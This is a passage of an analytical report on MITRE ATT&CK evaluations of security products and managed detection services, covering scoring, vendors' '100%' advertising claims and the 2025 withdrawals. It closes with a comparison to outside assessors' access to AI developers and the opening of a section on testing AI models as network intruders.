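Red Canary lost credit for another kind of omission. Its tools recorded the employee downloading an archive from a link, and its analysts correctly suspected a phishing email. But they had no direct evidence of one, and the company tells customers only what it is confident about. The alert therefore did not mention phishing, and MITRE gave no credit for the technique. With a real customer, Red Canary would have asked for more information. According to Critical Start, MITRE had no real mail server and had put the email straight into the employee's inbox,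 so the evidence may not have existed.

A low count can also result from both deliberate brevity and serious misses. Atos said it had reported the critical activity without overburdening the customer, but admitted it had not detected the download of the web shell or the theft of the password file. To learn why a provider's count is low, buyers have to read the reports and emails it sent, which MITRE published.

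### The providers' objections to the 2022 round

Purewal (2022), who ran detection and response at the provider WithSecure, complained that the scoring rewarded providers for listing everything that happened, whether or not it was relevant. He could not recall a customer thinking less of the service because a report left out some of the commands. In his experience, customers care about prompt notification, explanations that less technical people can follow, and sound advice on containment and recovery. He also found the attack too simple and wanted stealthier methods, such as injecting code into memory.

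WithSecure and Critical Start both objected to how MITRE handled time. Providers submitted their findings a day after the test ended, six days after it began. Purewal pointed out that a report on Monday's activity is much more useful on Monday than on Saturday. Critical Start said that MITRE had dropped measures of response time from the original plan. In its view, the test favoured collecting large amounts of raw data and analysing it afterwards, which is practical with six computers but not with thousands.

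These companies had middling or below-average results, so they had a reason to criticise the scoring. Their complaint about time is still convincing, because even a complete report can't prevent a theft if it arrives after the attacker has taken the database.

### Actionable reports and time to detect in 2024

The second round, whose results MITRE (2024) published in June 2024, dealt with several of these complaints. The attack was more complex. It started from a computer outside the providers' monitoring, using a valid password, then spread across two subsidiaries of a fictional company and ended with ransomware. MITRE counted only the 43 sub-steps it considered critical to the attack's success, so providers had less reason to list every minor command.

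MITRE also distinguished three levels of result, which Bitdefender's *Key Insights From the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations for Managed Services* (2024) explains. A sub-step was visible if the provider had collected enough data to identify it, and reported if the provider told the customer about it with sufficient context. A reported sub-step was also actionable if the report covered who was involved, what happened, when, where and why. "An intruder stole passwords" might count as reported, but to act on it the customer also needs to know which computer and accounts are affected.

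On average, providers reported 80% of the 43 sub-steps, and their reports were actionable for 65% of the 43. Almost one in five of the reported sub-steps therefore came without some of the detail that MITRE thought a customer would need.

The mean time to detect, the average time a provider took to identify activity and alert the customer, was 42 minutes across the providers. Bitdefender took 24 minutes, Field Effect (2026) says it took 11, and CrowdStrike took 4. These figures measure how late the alerts came, which the Delayed modifier in product rounds does not.

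Whether 42 minutes is fast enough depends on how quickly real intruders move. CrowdStrike says that criminals in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to get from the first computer to another. A customer alerted after 42 minutes would have 20 minutes left to respond to an intruder of average speed. The fastest intruder on CrowdStrike's records took a little over two minutes.

However, an average detection time can hide one dangerous delay among many quick detections, and it leaves out anything the provider never noticed. Buyers should therefore read it together with the share of sub-steps reported.

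MITRE also published the number of emails each provider sent. The average was about 130, and some providers sent more than 300. Sophos sent 24 and reported 84% of the sub-steps, while Bitdefender sent 54 and reported 95%. Both reported more sub-steps than the average provider with far fewer emails, so a customer can be well informed without receiving a lot of email. But none of these measures shows how often analysts raised an alarm over harmless activity.

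### The third round and the plans for 2026

MITRE Engenuity later invited providers to a third round, on cloud attacks, response and containment, and post-incident analysis. The first two rounds had not tested response. MITRE does not appear to have published any results from the third. In December 2025 MITRE described that year's product round as its first emulation of a cloud attack, so the third managed-services round had probably not taken place by then.

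MITRE's announcements for 2026 concern the enterprise round. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) promised that this round would have "no vendor-controlled results", and Trifiletti's principles for the year also apply to it. Field Effect, which sells MDR, said in May 2026 that it would take part in that year's evaluations but did not say which round. It may have meant the enterprise round, since Cyberani's 2025 entry was already part of a managed service.

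### How the test affects the analysts

MITRE withholds the adversary's name in these rounds, which makes them much closer to a real intrusion than the product rounds, but Red Canary's analysts guessed it during the 2022 attack. Early on, they noticed a file name that OilRig had used before and a web address alluding to a Persian poem. They also knew that MITRE liked to imitate well-known groups. They became almost certain it was OilRig when the attacker used a password-stealing program associated with the group in the third of the ten steps.

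Red Canary acknowledged that in a real intrusion it would have had more doubt. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Strikes Oil in MITRE Engenuity Managed Services Evaluation* (2022) says that the company's analysts also recognised the group as the attack progressed. The user names were another clue, because MITRE had named two employees after princes in Iranian mythology. Once analysts have identified the group, they can look up its usual methods and search for them. They would do this in a real incident too, but real attackers rarely leave such clear hints.

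The analysts also knew that an attack was coming within a few days. An analyst on an ordinary night shift may be watching many customers and expect most alerts to be harmless. A provider also has an incentive to assign more or better analysts than a normal customer would get, because its results will be public. CrowdStrike says that a separate team of threat hunters took part in 2024 and was "crucial in identifying and reporting steps to MITRE". That is fair if customers who buy the same service get the same help, but buyers should check that they do.

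The ban on responding can also let an attack continue past the point where a vendor would normally have stopped it. In 2022 Microsoft's software flagged the first document as malicious. Red Canary's automated response would have isolated the computer within 40 minutes of the download, more than an hour before the malware contacted the attacker's server. Critical Start also said that it would have stopped the attack early, and pointed out that MITRE had to turn off browser protections so the employee could download the document.

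MITRE had to let the attack continue, as in its detection tests, but this made it easy for analysts to recommend drastic measures. Advice to isolate the wrong server would have had no consequences in the test, so the results can't show whether analysts would have been as decisive when a mistake could harm the customer.

### From an alert to a human judgement

A product can earn the Technique label by showing that somebody stole passwords from a computer's memory. The customer then needs to know which passwords to change, so in 2022 Critical Start's analysts listed the accounts on the affected computer.

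According to CrowdStrike, providers in the 2024 evaluation had to establish who the attacker was, how they got in, when the activity began, whether any data had left the network, and which other systems might be affected. CrowdStrike's analysts found that the attacker was recording an employee's keystrokes. They then examined the infected program's memory and confirmed that the attacker had captured a domain administrator's password and could now control much of the network. An alert about the keystroke recording would not have established this by itself.

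Analysts' choices can affect results even when the software is the same. Red Canary relied at least partly on Microsoft's detection product in 2022 and reported 62 of the 74 techniques. Microsoft's own service, which presumably used the same product, reported 70. Different settings or additional tools may explain part of the gap, but Red Canary's account shows that it also lost credit because of its analysts' decisions about what to tell the customer.

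Bitdefender's 2024 results most clearly separate the software's part from the analysts' part. Its tools collected enough data to identify all 43 sub-steps, and its analysts reported 41 and gave actionable details for 40. A product round, or a test of AI intruders on a range without human defenders, could have produced only the first figure. The other two measure how much of the recorded attack the analysts recognised, considered worth reporting and explained well enough for a customer to act.

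## Step-by-step publication and the vendors' advertising of results

After each product round, MITRE publishes what it observed for every vendor at every sub-step, but it doesn't combine the results into a score. Vendors calculate their own scores for their advertising and choose what to count. Because MITRE's results are public, outsiders can check many of these claims.

### The published record

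MITRE's results page for each vendor lists the attack's steps and sub-steps in order. For each sub-step, it gives the ATT&CK technique, the detection category and any modifiers. In several rounds, MITRE also listed the type of data behind the detection. Screenshots show what the product displayed, so a buyer can judge how much an analyst would have had to read. MITRE separately publishes the emulation plan, which gives the command that the attacker ran, so a reader who doubts a Technique label can compare the command with the alert.

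Perotti and Pinch (2018), in *A Closer Look at MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation Data*, found no easy way to compare vendors on MITRE's website after the first round, although MITRE also offered the results as machine-readable JSON files. By 2021 MITRE had built one tool for comparing vendors and another for comparing techniques. Forrester considered these tools possibly the most important resources for buyers.

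MITRE publishes the products' detections but not the raw logs of the attack, as Shen and colleagues pointed out. Without the logs, the developer of a new product can't test it on the same data, and researchers can't easily find out why so many products missed a particular technique.

Exact response times were also missing from the rounds studied, but vendors advertise speed anyway. ESET claimed the "fastest detection times" in both of the 2025 attacks without giving any times. The product results from before 2024 don't include false-positive counts either.

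### Why MITRE gives no scores

MITRE's policy is to give no scores, rankings or ratings. MITRE Engenuity said that the evaluations are not a competitive analysis, and that it works with vendors separately to document how their products detect threats "in their own way". It also told buyers that one product may not fit every need and that they should consider factors it had not tested.

Forrester defended the policy on similar grounds in 2022. It added that detecting an attack modelled on a well-known group should be the minimum for a security product, so a high result is a poor basis for declaring a winner. eSecurity Planet's *Latest MITRE EDR Evaluations Contain Some Surprises* gives the more practical reason that vendors are more willing to take part if MITRE doesn't rank them.

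MITRE also restricts what vendors may say about the results. Its *Citation Policy*, as updated in January 2025, requires vendors to get approval for all commercial use of the results, link to the results, and make clear that any assessment of performance is their own. They may not use words such as "won", "scored", "ranked" or "dominated", cite metrics that MITRE did not assess, or suggest that another participant did worse. MITRE can suspend the results of a vendor that violates the policy. Journalists may quote the results without approval.

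Vendors had used such words before. Within minutes of the 2020 round's results coming out, one vendor emailed Forrester to say it had "dominated" the evaluation. After the 2023 round, CrowdStrike had a web page titled "CrowdStrike dominates MITRE evaluations".

By 2025 the language was milder, possibly in part because of MITRE's rules. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* reported that vendors avoided declaring victory outright, although several boasted of 100% results. ESET still wrote that it had "tied for first place" in the protection tests, and CrowdStrike's *100% detection. 100% protection. Zero false positives* advertised "perfect scores" beside a chart comparing it with competitors. Both are hard to reconcile with the January text, so MITRE had either relaxed its rules by then or was not enforcing them strictly.

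### Several leaders in one round

A vendor can look better by choosing a favourable denominator, the total from which it calculates a percentage. The Carbanak and FIN7 round of 2020 had 20 steps, which MITRE divided into 174 sub-steps. A product could therefore lead on several different counts:

| Vendor | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | 174 of 174 | Sub-steps with at least telemetry |
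| SentinelOne | 159 of 174 | Sub-steps with an analytic detection |
| CrowdStrike | 20 of 20 | Steps with at least one alert |
| Check Point | 330 | All detections, including several for the same sub-step |
| Palo Alto Networks | 100% | Attacks blocked in the protection tests |

SentinelOne's figures come from its *MITRE ATT&CK Framework (Engenuity)* (2021), in which the company promised "no number fudging". SC Media reported Check Point's total after noting that MITRE did not rank the products. eSecurity Planet reported Palo Alto Networks' claim and ranked all 29 vendors by visibility, with SentinelOne first.

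CrowdStrike announced "100% detection coverage" because its product had raised an alert during each of the 20 steps. Its post mentioned the 174 sub-steps but not how many of them the product had detected. A step had almost nine sub-steps on average, and an alert on any one of them was enough. In principle, a product could have reached 100% with 20 well-placed alerts while missing the other 154 sub-steps. (A test of AI intruders has a similar choice, because a model can reach every stage of an attack without completing every action in it.)

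Shen and colleagues counted 152 of the 174 sub-steps as recorded by CrowdStrike's product and 22 as missed. The product raised no alert on 88 of the recorded sub-steps. It raised an alert on the other 64, which is 42% of those it recorded and 37% of the total.

Elsewhere, the same study puts CrowdStrike's visibility at 87.4% and its analytic coverage at 46.2% of the visible sub-steps. The visibility figure matches the count of 152 out of 174 sub-steps and is consistent with eSecurity Planet's ranking, which placed CrowdStrike in the top ten and McAfee thirteenth with just under 87%. But analytic coverage of 46.2% would mean about 70 sub-steps with an alert instead of 64, and the study doesn't explain the difference. A recount of MITRE's results would settle which figure is right, but on either one CrowdStrike's product raised no alert on about three-fifths of the attack's sub-steps.

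The researchers wrote that CrowdStrike's claim did not align with the results. That is a little too strong, because 64 alerts could easily include at least one for every step. The claim seems to have been true but incomplete, and it was misleading because most readers would take "100% detection coverage" to mean that the product had missed nothing. WithSecure's product also recorded 152 of the 174 sub-steps, and WithSecure's *Carbanak+FIN7* reported this as 87%.

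CrowdStrike justified counting steps by arguing that analysts don't want a separate alert for each event, and that its product had combined weak signals into incidents, cutting the number of alerts by 90%. One clear alert at each stage may well be better for an analyst than nine vague ones, but the argument would have been just as persuasive with the sub-step results printed next to it. After the 2023 round, when its sub-step results were also perfect, CrowdStrike advertised them as 100% visibility and 100% analytic coverage.

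Other vendors counted steps too. According to Cynet, one vendor that had detected only 67% of the sub-steps in 2023 announced 100% detection. Cynet explained that vendors often use "detection" for steps and "visibility" for sub-steps, so a buyer who doesn't know this could easily mistake a result for steps for the harder result for sub-steps.

### Claims of 100% in 2024 and 2025

Some advertisements gave readers enough information to interpret them. Murray reported in *Sophos excels in the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that Sophos got the Technique label for 100% of the actions in the Windows and Linux attacks, and for 78 of 80 actions across all three attacks. A reader can work out that both shortfalls were on macOS.

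Palo Alto Networks claimed Technique labels for 100% of sub-steps in both 2023 and 2024, without delays or configuration changes. This is a stronger claim than most because it excludes any detections the company could have added by reconfiguring the product overnight. A buyer still can't tell from it how the product treated harmless activity.

William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors in the 2024 round had detected 100% of the attack but also had a false-positive rate of 90%. He did not name them. If he was referring to the 20 false-positive checks in the detection tests, a 90% rate would mean 18 false positives. A vendor with that result could truthfully advertise 100% detection, even though its product had barely distinguished the attack from ordinary work.

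In 2025, three companies used "100%" for different achievements:

- Cybereason reported detections for all 90 sub-steps without configuration changes.
- CrowdStrike reported Technique-level detail for every sub-step. A footnote on its web page disclosed that the detection results came from the run after configuration changes.
- Sophos reported "100% detection coverage". This must include less detailed labels, because Sophos got the Technique label for 86 of the 90 sub-steps even after configuration changes.

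All three detection claims could be true, but they would mean different things to a customer. Cybereason's claim describes the product as it entered the test, whereas CrowdStrike's describes what its engineers could achieve after seeing the attack. CrowdStrike did disclose the difference, but readers had to reach the footnote to learn this. Its blog post on the results gave the equivalent information in a chart caption, which said the figures came from "after all execution runs were completed".

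CrowdStrike's "100% protection" also refers to just five attacks. The evaluation had seven protection tests, but MITRE discarded one and another contained only harmless activity.

Cybereason advertised "perfect scores in detection and protection with no false positives", but the claim of no false positives appears to be false. Forrester reported that Cybereason's product had blocked harmless activity in the noise test. Cybereason also mentions in its post that it excluded "irrelevant setup noise" from its detections, but that can't explain the discrepancy, because the noise test was one of the protection tests.

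Vendors can also mislead buyers about their competitors. After the 2024 round, Cynet accused some vendors of comparing themselves only with selected rivals, or with companies that had not taken part. It also said some had counted sub-steps labelled Not Applicable as misses.

If a competitor flags 57 of the 60 sub-steps that apply to it and MITRE marks another 20 Not Applicable, the correct figure is 57 of 60, or 95%. Counting the 20 as misses lowers it to 57 of 80, or 71%. If the 20 were on Macs that the product doesn't support, a company with many Macs might reasonably care about the lower figure. But MITRE also uses the label when a technical fault affects a sub-step, and in that case the lower figure is wrong. Cynet competes with the vendors it criticised and did not name them, so readers can't check how common these practices were.

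### Forrester's explanations and the vendors' replies

After the 2024 round, Allie Mellen, an analyst at Forrester, advised buyers not to trust claims of 100%. She thought a vendor that made such a claim was probably doing at least one of three things: showing only the results that helped it, using settings that would be unrealistic on a customer's network, or treating the evaluation as a competition instead of a chance to improve.

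The advertisements support the charge of selective reporting. CrowdStrike's claim about 20 steps is a clear example, and its 2025 headline is a milder one. It is harder to prove that vendors used unrealistic settings, because MITRE's descriptions of the products' initial configurations are often short. Treating the evaluation as a competition may explain why a vendor would advertise 100%, but not how the product achieved that score.

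Mellen's list leaves out the possibility that a product detected everything under reasonable settings. She doubted that this would be desirable, because some techniques in ATT&CK are often harmless. Examples include launching a Unix shell, a program for typing commands, and running AppleScript, Apple's automation language, which MITRE used in 2024 to generate harmless background activity.

This objection was strong before 2024, when a product could flag everything and get a perfect result without penalty. Since then, buyers have been able to look up how many harmless actions the product flagged and how many alerts it issued in the same round. If both numbers are low, a claim of 100% deserves more credit than Mellen gives it, although there are too few false-positive checks to be conclusive.

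Vendors largely agree with her about noisy products. Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, told TechSpective (2025) that a product that raised huge numbers of alerts "to game the test" would be unusable in practice. ESET went further by publishing its detection score of 66.67%. Its chief technology officer, Juraj Malcho, argued that a vendor could claim to have won the evaluation but still fail the analysts who use its product. ESET was also defending a comparatively low result, but readers could use the published score to challenge its argument.

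### Would an official ranking help?

Shen and colleagues argued that MITRE's refusal to interpret its results lets vendors distort them, contrary to the purpose of the evaluations. Chelmo compared the results to a Rorschach inkblot test and wanted MITRE to present its own findings in a webcast on the day of release. After the 2023 round, CrowdStrike advertised its own 100% results and then warned buyers that they would be "flooded with claims" because MITRE left interpretation to vendors and customers.

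The main argument against an official ranking is that vendors would try even harder to game it. They would tune their products to whatever formula MITRE used. In 2020, a ranking by visibility would have rewarded vendors for recording as much as possible, and a ranking by Technique labels would have rewarded them for flagging everything. First place with MITRE's endorsement would also be better advertising than a percentage the vendor had calculated itself.

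Forrester's experience partly supports this argument. Its analysis of the first round included a scoring method for ranking the quality of detections. Endgame (2019) said in a February 2019 press release that, based on Forrester's guide, it "leads the pack" in real-time alerts. After the second round, the analyst responsible wrote in Forrester's *Initial Thoughts From Round 2 Of MITRE’s Enterprise ATT&CK Evaluation* that publishing a "simple score" was one of his biggest regrets, because people were still using it to show which product was best. He believed that vendors design products for different kinds of buyers, which a single score can't reflect.

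But this doesn't show that vendors will cheat to improve a score, only that they will advertise it. Vendors already tuned their products for the test, even though MITRE has never published an official ranking. Nobody knows how much worse a ranking would have made this, but it probably would have made it somewhat worse, because vendors would all have been competing for first place.

MITRE could interpret its results without naming a winner. It could publish the same few figures for every vendor: the share of applicable sub-steps with an analytic detection before and after configuration changes, and the numbers of false positives and alerts. It could then require any vendor that advertised one of these figures to print the others beside it. Vendors would tune their products to these figures as well, but a product that detects more of an attack without flagging more harmless activity is also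 better for customers.

MITRE can already restrict how vendors advertise their results, because they need its approval first. Its ban on metrics it did not assess would arguably rule out percentages based on whole steps, since its own summary figures count sub-steps. But so far the policy has focused on which words vendors may use, so a vendor that avoids the word "won" can still print "100%" in large type and explain in a footnote what it counted.

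### Who could use the open data

Eight days after MITRE published the first round, Perotti and Pinch of the consultancy Security Risk Advisors had turned the JSON files of results into a public database. They found that CrowdStrike had detected the most techniques and SentinelOne the second most. When they counted only the two strongest detection categories, CrowdStrike stayed first but SentinelOne fell to last of the seven vendors. They warned readers not to treat either count as a ranking of product quality.

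Forrester's analyst published his code as well. When people asked after the second round why he had counted more missed sub-steps than MITRE, he explained that he ignored detections that depended on configuration changes or came only from a vendor's human analysts. Readers who disagreed with this choice could see its effect and recalculate the results. Shen and colleagues later used the published record to examine four rounds and show that CrowdStrike's 20 steps revealed little.

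Most buyers don't have the time or skill for such work. Forrester reported in 2025 that many of the security practitioners it spoke to struggled to understand the results, partly because there was so much data and partly because MITRE had not said which outcomes were better. Many buyers therefore rely on summaries, which may also reach them through a vendor. Bitdefender, for example, promoted Forrester's analysis of the 2024 round as a way to cut through "the marketing noise".

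Independent checking also depends on MITRE continuing to release the data in a usable form. When Chelmo wrote about the 2025 round in January 2026, about a month after the results were released, the raw JSON file was not accessible. Anyone who wanted to repeat Perotti and Pinch's analysis would first have had to collect the results from the website.

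## Why vendors withdrew in 2025 and what sustains a voluntary test

MITRE's data cover only the products whose makers chose to enter. Eleven vendors took part in 2025, down from about 30 two years earlier. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, three of the best-known companies in the market, announced that they would not take part.

### Participation by round

| Round | Participants |
|---|---|
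| 2018 | 12 |
| 2019 | 21 |
| 2020 | 29 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 29 or 30 |
| 2024 | 19 |
| 2025 | 11 |

The 2018 figure includes five vendors whose results MITRE added after publishing the first seven. For 2023, Poireault gives 30 participants and Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) gives 29.

On either figure, the larger drop in participation came in 2024, before the three announcements. CrowdStrike did not take part that year. Infosecurity Magazine cited a Reddit user who claimed to work for the company and suggested that the test would have come too soon after the worldwide outage its software caused in July 2024.

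MITRE's published participant lists for 2024 and 2025 show more turnover than the totals do. Eleven of the 19 vendors from 2024 left, while Acronis and Cyberani joined and CrowdStrike came back. The three companies whose departures made the news were a minority of those that left, which also included Bitdefender, Check Point, Cisco and Trellix.

### What the three companies said

Microsoft was the first vendor to withdraw, on 13 June 2025. Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that staying out would free resources for new products and for the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme to improve its own security. Selvaraj also credited the evaluations with helping Microsoft improve its products.

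The other two followed on 12 September, three months before the results came out. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted its engineers to work on customer projects and its product plans. It gave the evaluations qualified praise, writing that "done right, nothing has come close". Palo Alto Networks said it was redirecting its engineering and testing resources after six years of taking part. It cited its 100% results in the previous two rounds and said it would keep working with two other testers, SE Labs and AV-Comparatives.

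None of the three vendors said how much the test had cost them. When Infosecurity Magazine asked for more detail, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks declined to comment and Microsoft did not reply.

### How well the explanations hold up

The demand on engineers' time is the explanation with the most direct support. All three companies cited competing priorities, and MITRE's Charles Clancy, who said he was in close contact with them, agreed that taking part ties up a lot of staff. The test takes only a few days per vendor, so most of the work is probably preparation. Vendors impose much of that work on each other, because if a company's rivals spend months tuning their products for the announced adversary, it has to do the same or risk looking worse. No vendor has published its staffing, so these points about preparation are inference.

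Cost can't fully explain Palo Alto Networks' withdrawal, however. Within about a year, the company had joined both the pilot and the public round of a rival test run by SE Labs, so it still had people available for testing and chose to use them elsewhere.

Clancy also conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard. He told Infosecurity Magazine that his team raises the difficulty every year so that vendors will improve their products in preparation, and "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". Vishal Santharam, a product manager at ManageEngine, which was developing its own EDR product, pointed to the alert counts introduced in 2024 and to the cloud environment, where vendors had not been tested before. The 2024 round had already embarrassed some participants, whose false-positive rates exceeded their detection rates, MITRE's William Booth told CyberScoop.

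Good evidence shows that the test had become more demanding, but there is less evidence that this drove the three companies away. Palo Alto Networks had a perfect detection result in 2024, and Microsoft reported no false positives. Several vendors that stayed for 2025 advertised 100% detection. The extra difficulty may have been mainly in the preparation, since a vendor that wanted to see the whole attack now had to set up cloud and identity monitoring as well as endpoint sensors.

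A third explanation is that successful vendors had little left to gain. A company with a perfect result can only match it or do worse, and a second perfect result attracts less attention than the first. SentinelOne had already detected 108 of 109 sub-steps in 2022, according to Techzine. But no company has given this as its reason, and other vendors with similar results took part again. CrowdStrike advertised 100% in 2023, missed a year and returned. Sophos stayed after falling short on only two of 80 actions in 2024.

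Some critics thought the test had lost its value. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike and a former Microsoft researcher, called it "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, called it a distraction from building better products. Techzine, citing Forrester, described a flaw in the 2024 round, where some results depended on success at an earlier stage, so one missed alert could count as two failures.

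Neither Gofman nor Garrity worked for a company that withdrew. Gofman's employer took part in 2025 and advertised its results. Of the three vendors that withdrew, only Microsoft had publicly criticized the test's design. It rejected the 2024 protection tests as unrealistic six months before it withdrew, though its withdrawal statement didn't mention them.

Gofman and Forrester also suggested vaguer reasons, without offering evidence. Gofman thought that budget pressure on MITRE and on CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had given vendors an opportunity to step back. Forrester mentioned the economy and changes in the market.

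The last explanation is that MITRE stopped holding a yearly forum at which vendors helped to set the test's objectives. Clancy admitted that the forum had lapsed "over the last couple of years". The lapse could therefore help to explain the drop in 2024 as well, unlike the cloud environment, which was new in 2025. No vendor has confirmed that the lapse influenced its decision to withdraw.

### MITRE's response

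In September 2025, within days of the second and third withdrawals, Clancy publicly promised to revive the forum for 2026. Trifiletti, writing for MITRE before the 2025 results, attributed changes in participation to the "natural tempo" of the programme and invited outsiders to help shape the next round's design and metrics. Participation fell by more than 60% in two years, which is hard to explain as normal variation, but the invitation did address the lapse Clancy had admitted.

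MITRE also created an advisory council, which it announced alongside version 18 of the ATT&CK catalogue, as SecurityWeek reported. MITRE (2026) named the 12 members on 25 February. Two work for MITRE, and the others include staff of Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase and CISA. None work for SentinelOne or Palo Alto Networks. The council advises on strategy, methods and the programme's long-term survival, but has no authority over MITRE.

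Poireault presented the council as support for a programme that includes the evaluations. However, MITRE's announcement is about the catalogue and doesn't mention the evaluations. The council would give vendors unhappy with the test at most an indirect say in it.

The rules for 2026 could matter more. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised "no vendor-controlled results" but didn't explain what that means. If it means an end to retests after configuration changes, buyers would trust the results more easily, and each vendor's test would be shorter. Vendors would also lose the chance to fix a bad result, which could discourage some from entering.

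MITRE does not appear to have published a list of participants or any results by early December 2026, so it is unclear how many vendors have entered. Field Effect may have entered, and ManageEngine said in 2025 that it intended to join. The previous year's results came out on 10 December, so the 2026 results may not be late.

### SE Labs' rival test

On 15 September 2026 the British testing company SE Labs launched PIVOT, a programme in which its staff imitate known hacking groups from the break-in to the theft or destruction of data. They began testing in July and planned to finish in October, with results due in January 2027.

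The participants named so far are CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Broadcom, which owns the Symantec and Carbon Black brands. Poireault noted that all five have entered MITRE's evaluations at some point, but only CrowdStrike and Sophos did in 2025.

Several of SE Labs' rules address weaknesses in MITRE's method. According to its *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, the company keeps the hacking groups secret until testing ends. Vendors learn the start and end dates but not when the attacks will come. SE Labs also bans artificial setups and encourages vendors to use the configurations their customers typically have, though someone still has to decide what counts as typical. A vendor that doesn't know which group it will face has less reason to spend months preparing for a particular one, which may make the test cheaper to enter.

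PIVOT also measures how far the attacker gets. This distinguishes a product that interrupted an attack before serious harm from one that detected the intruder but let them take over more machines. A count of detections could favour the second product because it had more of the attack to detect.

Before publication, analysts at Forrester and Gartner, another research firm, will examine the underlying evidence and add their own interpretation. MITRE leaves this work to readers of its website. Both firms have vendors as clients, so their review is independent of SE Labs but not entirely independent of the industry.

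PIVOT is still voluntary, and entry was initially by invitation. SE Labs ran the pilot in private with six named vendors, including Cisco and Trend Micro. Neither is among the vendors announced for the public round, though SE Labs' list may be incomplete. A private pilot lets a vendor see how its product performs before deciding whether to be tested in public. SE Labs has promised to publish every participant's full results, so a vendor can't hide a poor result once it has entered, but it can still choose not to enter.

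### Who pays and who can leave

Vendors spend staff time on MITRE's evaluations, and in 2018 they also paid a fee. Buyers read the results for free, including those who then choose a competitor's product. In return for taking part, vendors get advice on improving their products and something to advertise.

The changes that helped buyers most made this exchange worse for vendors. Checks for false positives raised the risk of an embarrassing result, and MITRE's advertising rules limited how vendors could use a good one. Yet MITRE needs vendors to return, which is awkward for an organization that tests their products. Clancy described them to Infosecurity Magazine as "repeat customers".

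In theory, a voluntary test can keep its vendors as long as buyers assume the worst about those that stay out. The best vendors would enter to avoid being mistaken for bad ones. That would lower the average quality of the absentees and give the next-best vendors a reason to enter too, until only the worst remained outside. After three leading companies left to concentrate on their products, however, buyers could no longer tell whether an absent vendor feared its result or thought the test a waste of time, which makes it easier for the next vendor to leave.

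### How departures change the average

Suppose ten vendors enter a test. The following year every product performs exactly as before, but the four weakest vendors stay away to avoid bad publicity. The strongest also leaves, because it would gain too little to justify the cost.

| Participants | Share of the attack detected | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 98, 96, 95, 90, 85, 70, 60, 50, 45, 41 | 73% |
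| Without the four weakest | 98, 96, 95, 90, 85, 70 | 89% |
| Without the strongest as well | 96, 95, 90, 85, 70 | 87% |

The average rises by 14 percentage points although no product has improved. The departure of the strongest vendor hardly affects the average, because its result was close to those of the vendors that stayed. A reader can avoid mistaking the rise for improvement by comparing only the five vendors that took part both times, whose average was 87% in both years.

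Techzine suspected that something similar had happened to MITRE's results. It put the average detection rate at 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. It wrote that two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack in 2024, and that the average was almost 100% in 2025 because the weaker vendors had left. The 2025 average was at most 97%, since ESET, one of the eleven vendors, had a detection score of only 66.67%.

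If Techzine's figures are right, departures can't account for the whole rise in scores. About two-thirds of the 19 vendors, or 13, scored low in 2024. Eleven vendors left, but two of them, Palo Alto Networks and Bitdefender, had detected 100% and 91% of the attack that year. So at most nine low scorers left, and about four must have stayed and done far better in 2025. Better products, different attacks and retests could all have contributed.

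The managed-services evaluations also lost participants. MITRE named 16 providers in the first round and 11 in the second, only eight of which had taken part before. Those that did not return included Atos, which had reported the fewest techniques in 2022, and Critical Start and WithSecure, which had criticised the scoring after middling or poor results. CrowdStrike, which had reported the most techniques, did return. This pattern fits the idea that results influence who returns, though with so few providers it could be chance.

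MITRE could expose such distortions by publishing a separate average for vendors that took part in consecutive rounds. It could also ask vendors to commit before it reveals anything about the adversary, and name those that later withdraw.

### Access to AI developers

Outside assessors of AI models depend on the companies they assess in much the same way. Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but an assessor needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or the developer's internal records.

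Two leading developers have recently widened this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

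OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The parallel with MITRE is close in some respects. The developers volunteered, and hosting assessors takes up their employees' time. A company gets publicity from a favourable report, but an unfavourable one might make it less cooperative next time. Assessors who want to be invited back therefore have a reason to be tactful, as MITRE has with its repeat customers. Developers that admit no assessors leave a gap in the public record, and outsiders can't tell whether they have something to hide.

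A single departure would do more damage to AI testing, though, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. MITRE lost three major vendors and could still publish a comparison of 11 products. AI assessments are also harder to compare. MITRE runs the same attack against every product, but OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor, so two reports may cover different questions.

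A new Illinois law will make annual independent audits mandatory for large frontier developers starting in 2028, the first such requirement in the US, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Microsoft could skip MITRE's test because its engineers were busy, which left its absence open to interpretation. A developer covered by the Illinois law would break the law if it skipped an audit for the same reason.

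However, a legal duty to be audited doesn't guarantee the kind of access METR now has. A developer might satisfy the law with a narrower audit and end its voluntary arrangements, and smaller developers that the law doesn't cover could still refuse all auditors. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners therefore makes its own arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes.

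## How AI models are tested as intruders in 2026

Government researchers, consultancies and security companies now test how far an AI model can break into a network by itself. They usually report whether the model reached its goal, and sometimes how long it took and what it cost. Few report whether a defender would have noticed the intrusion, although that is the main thing MITRE records.

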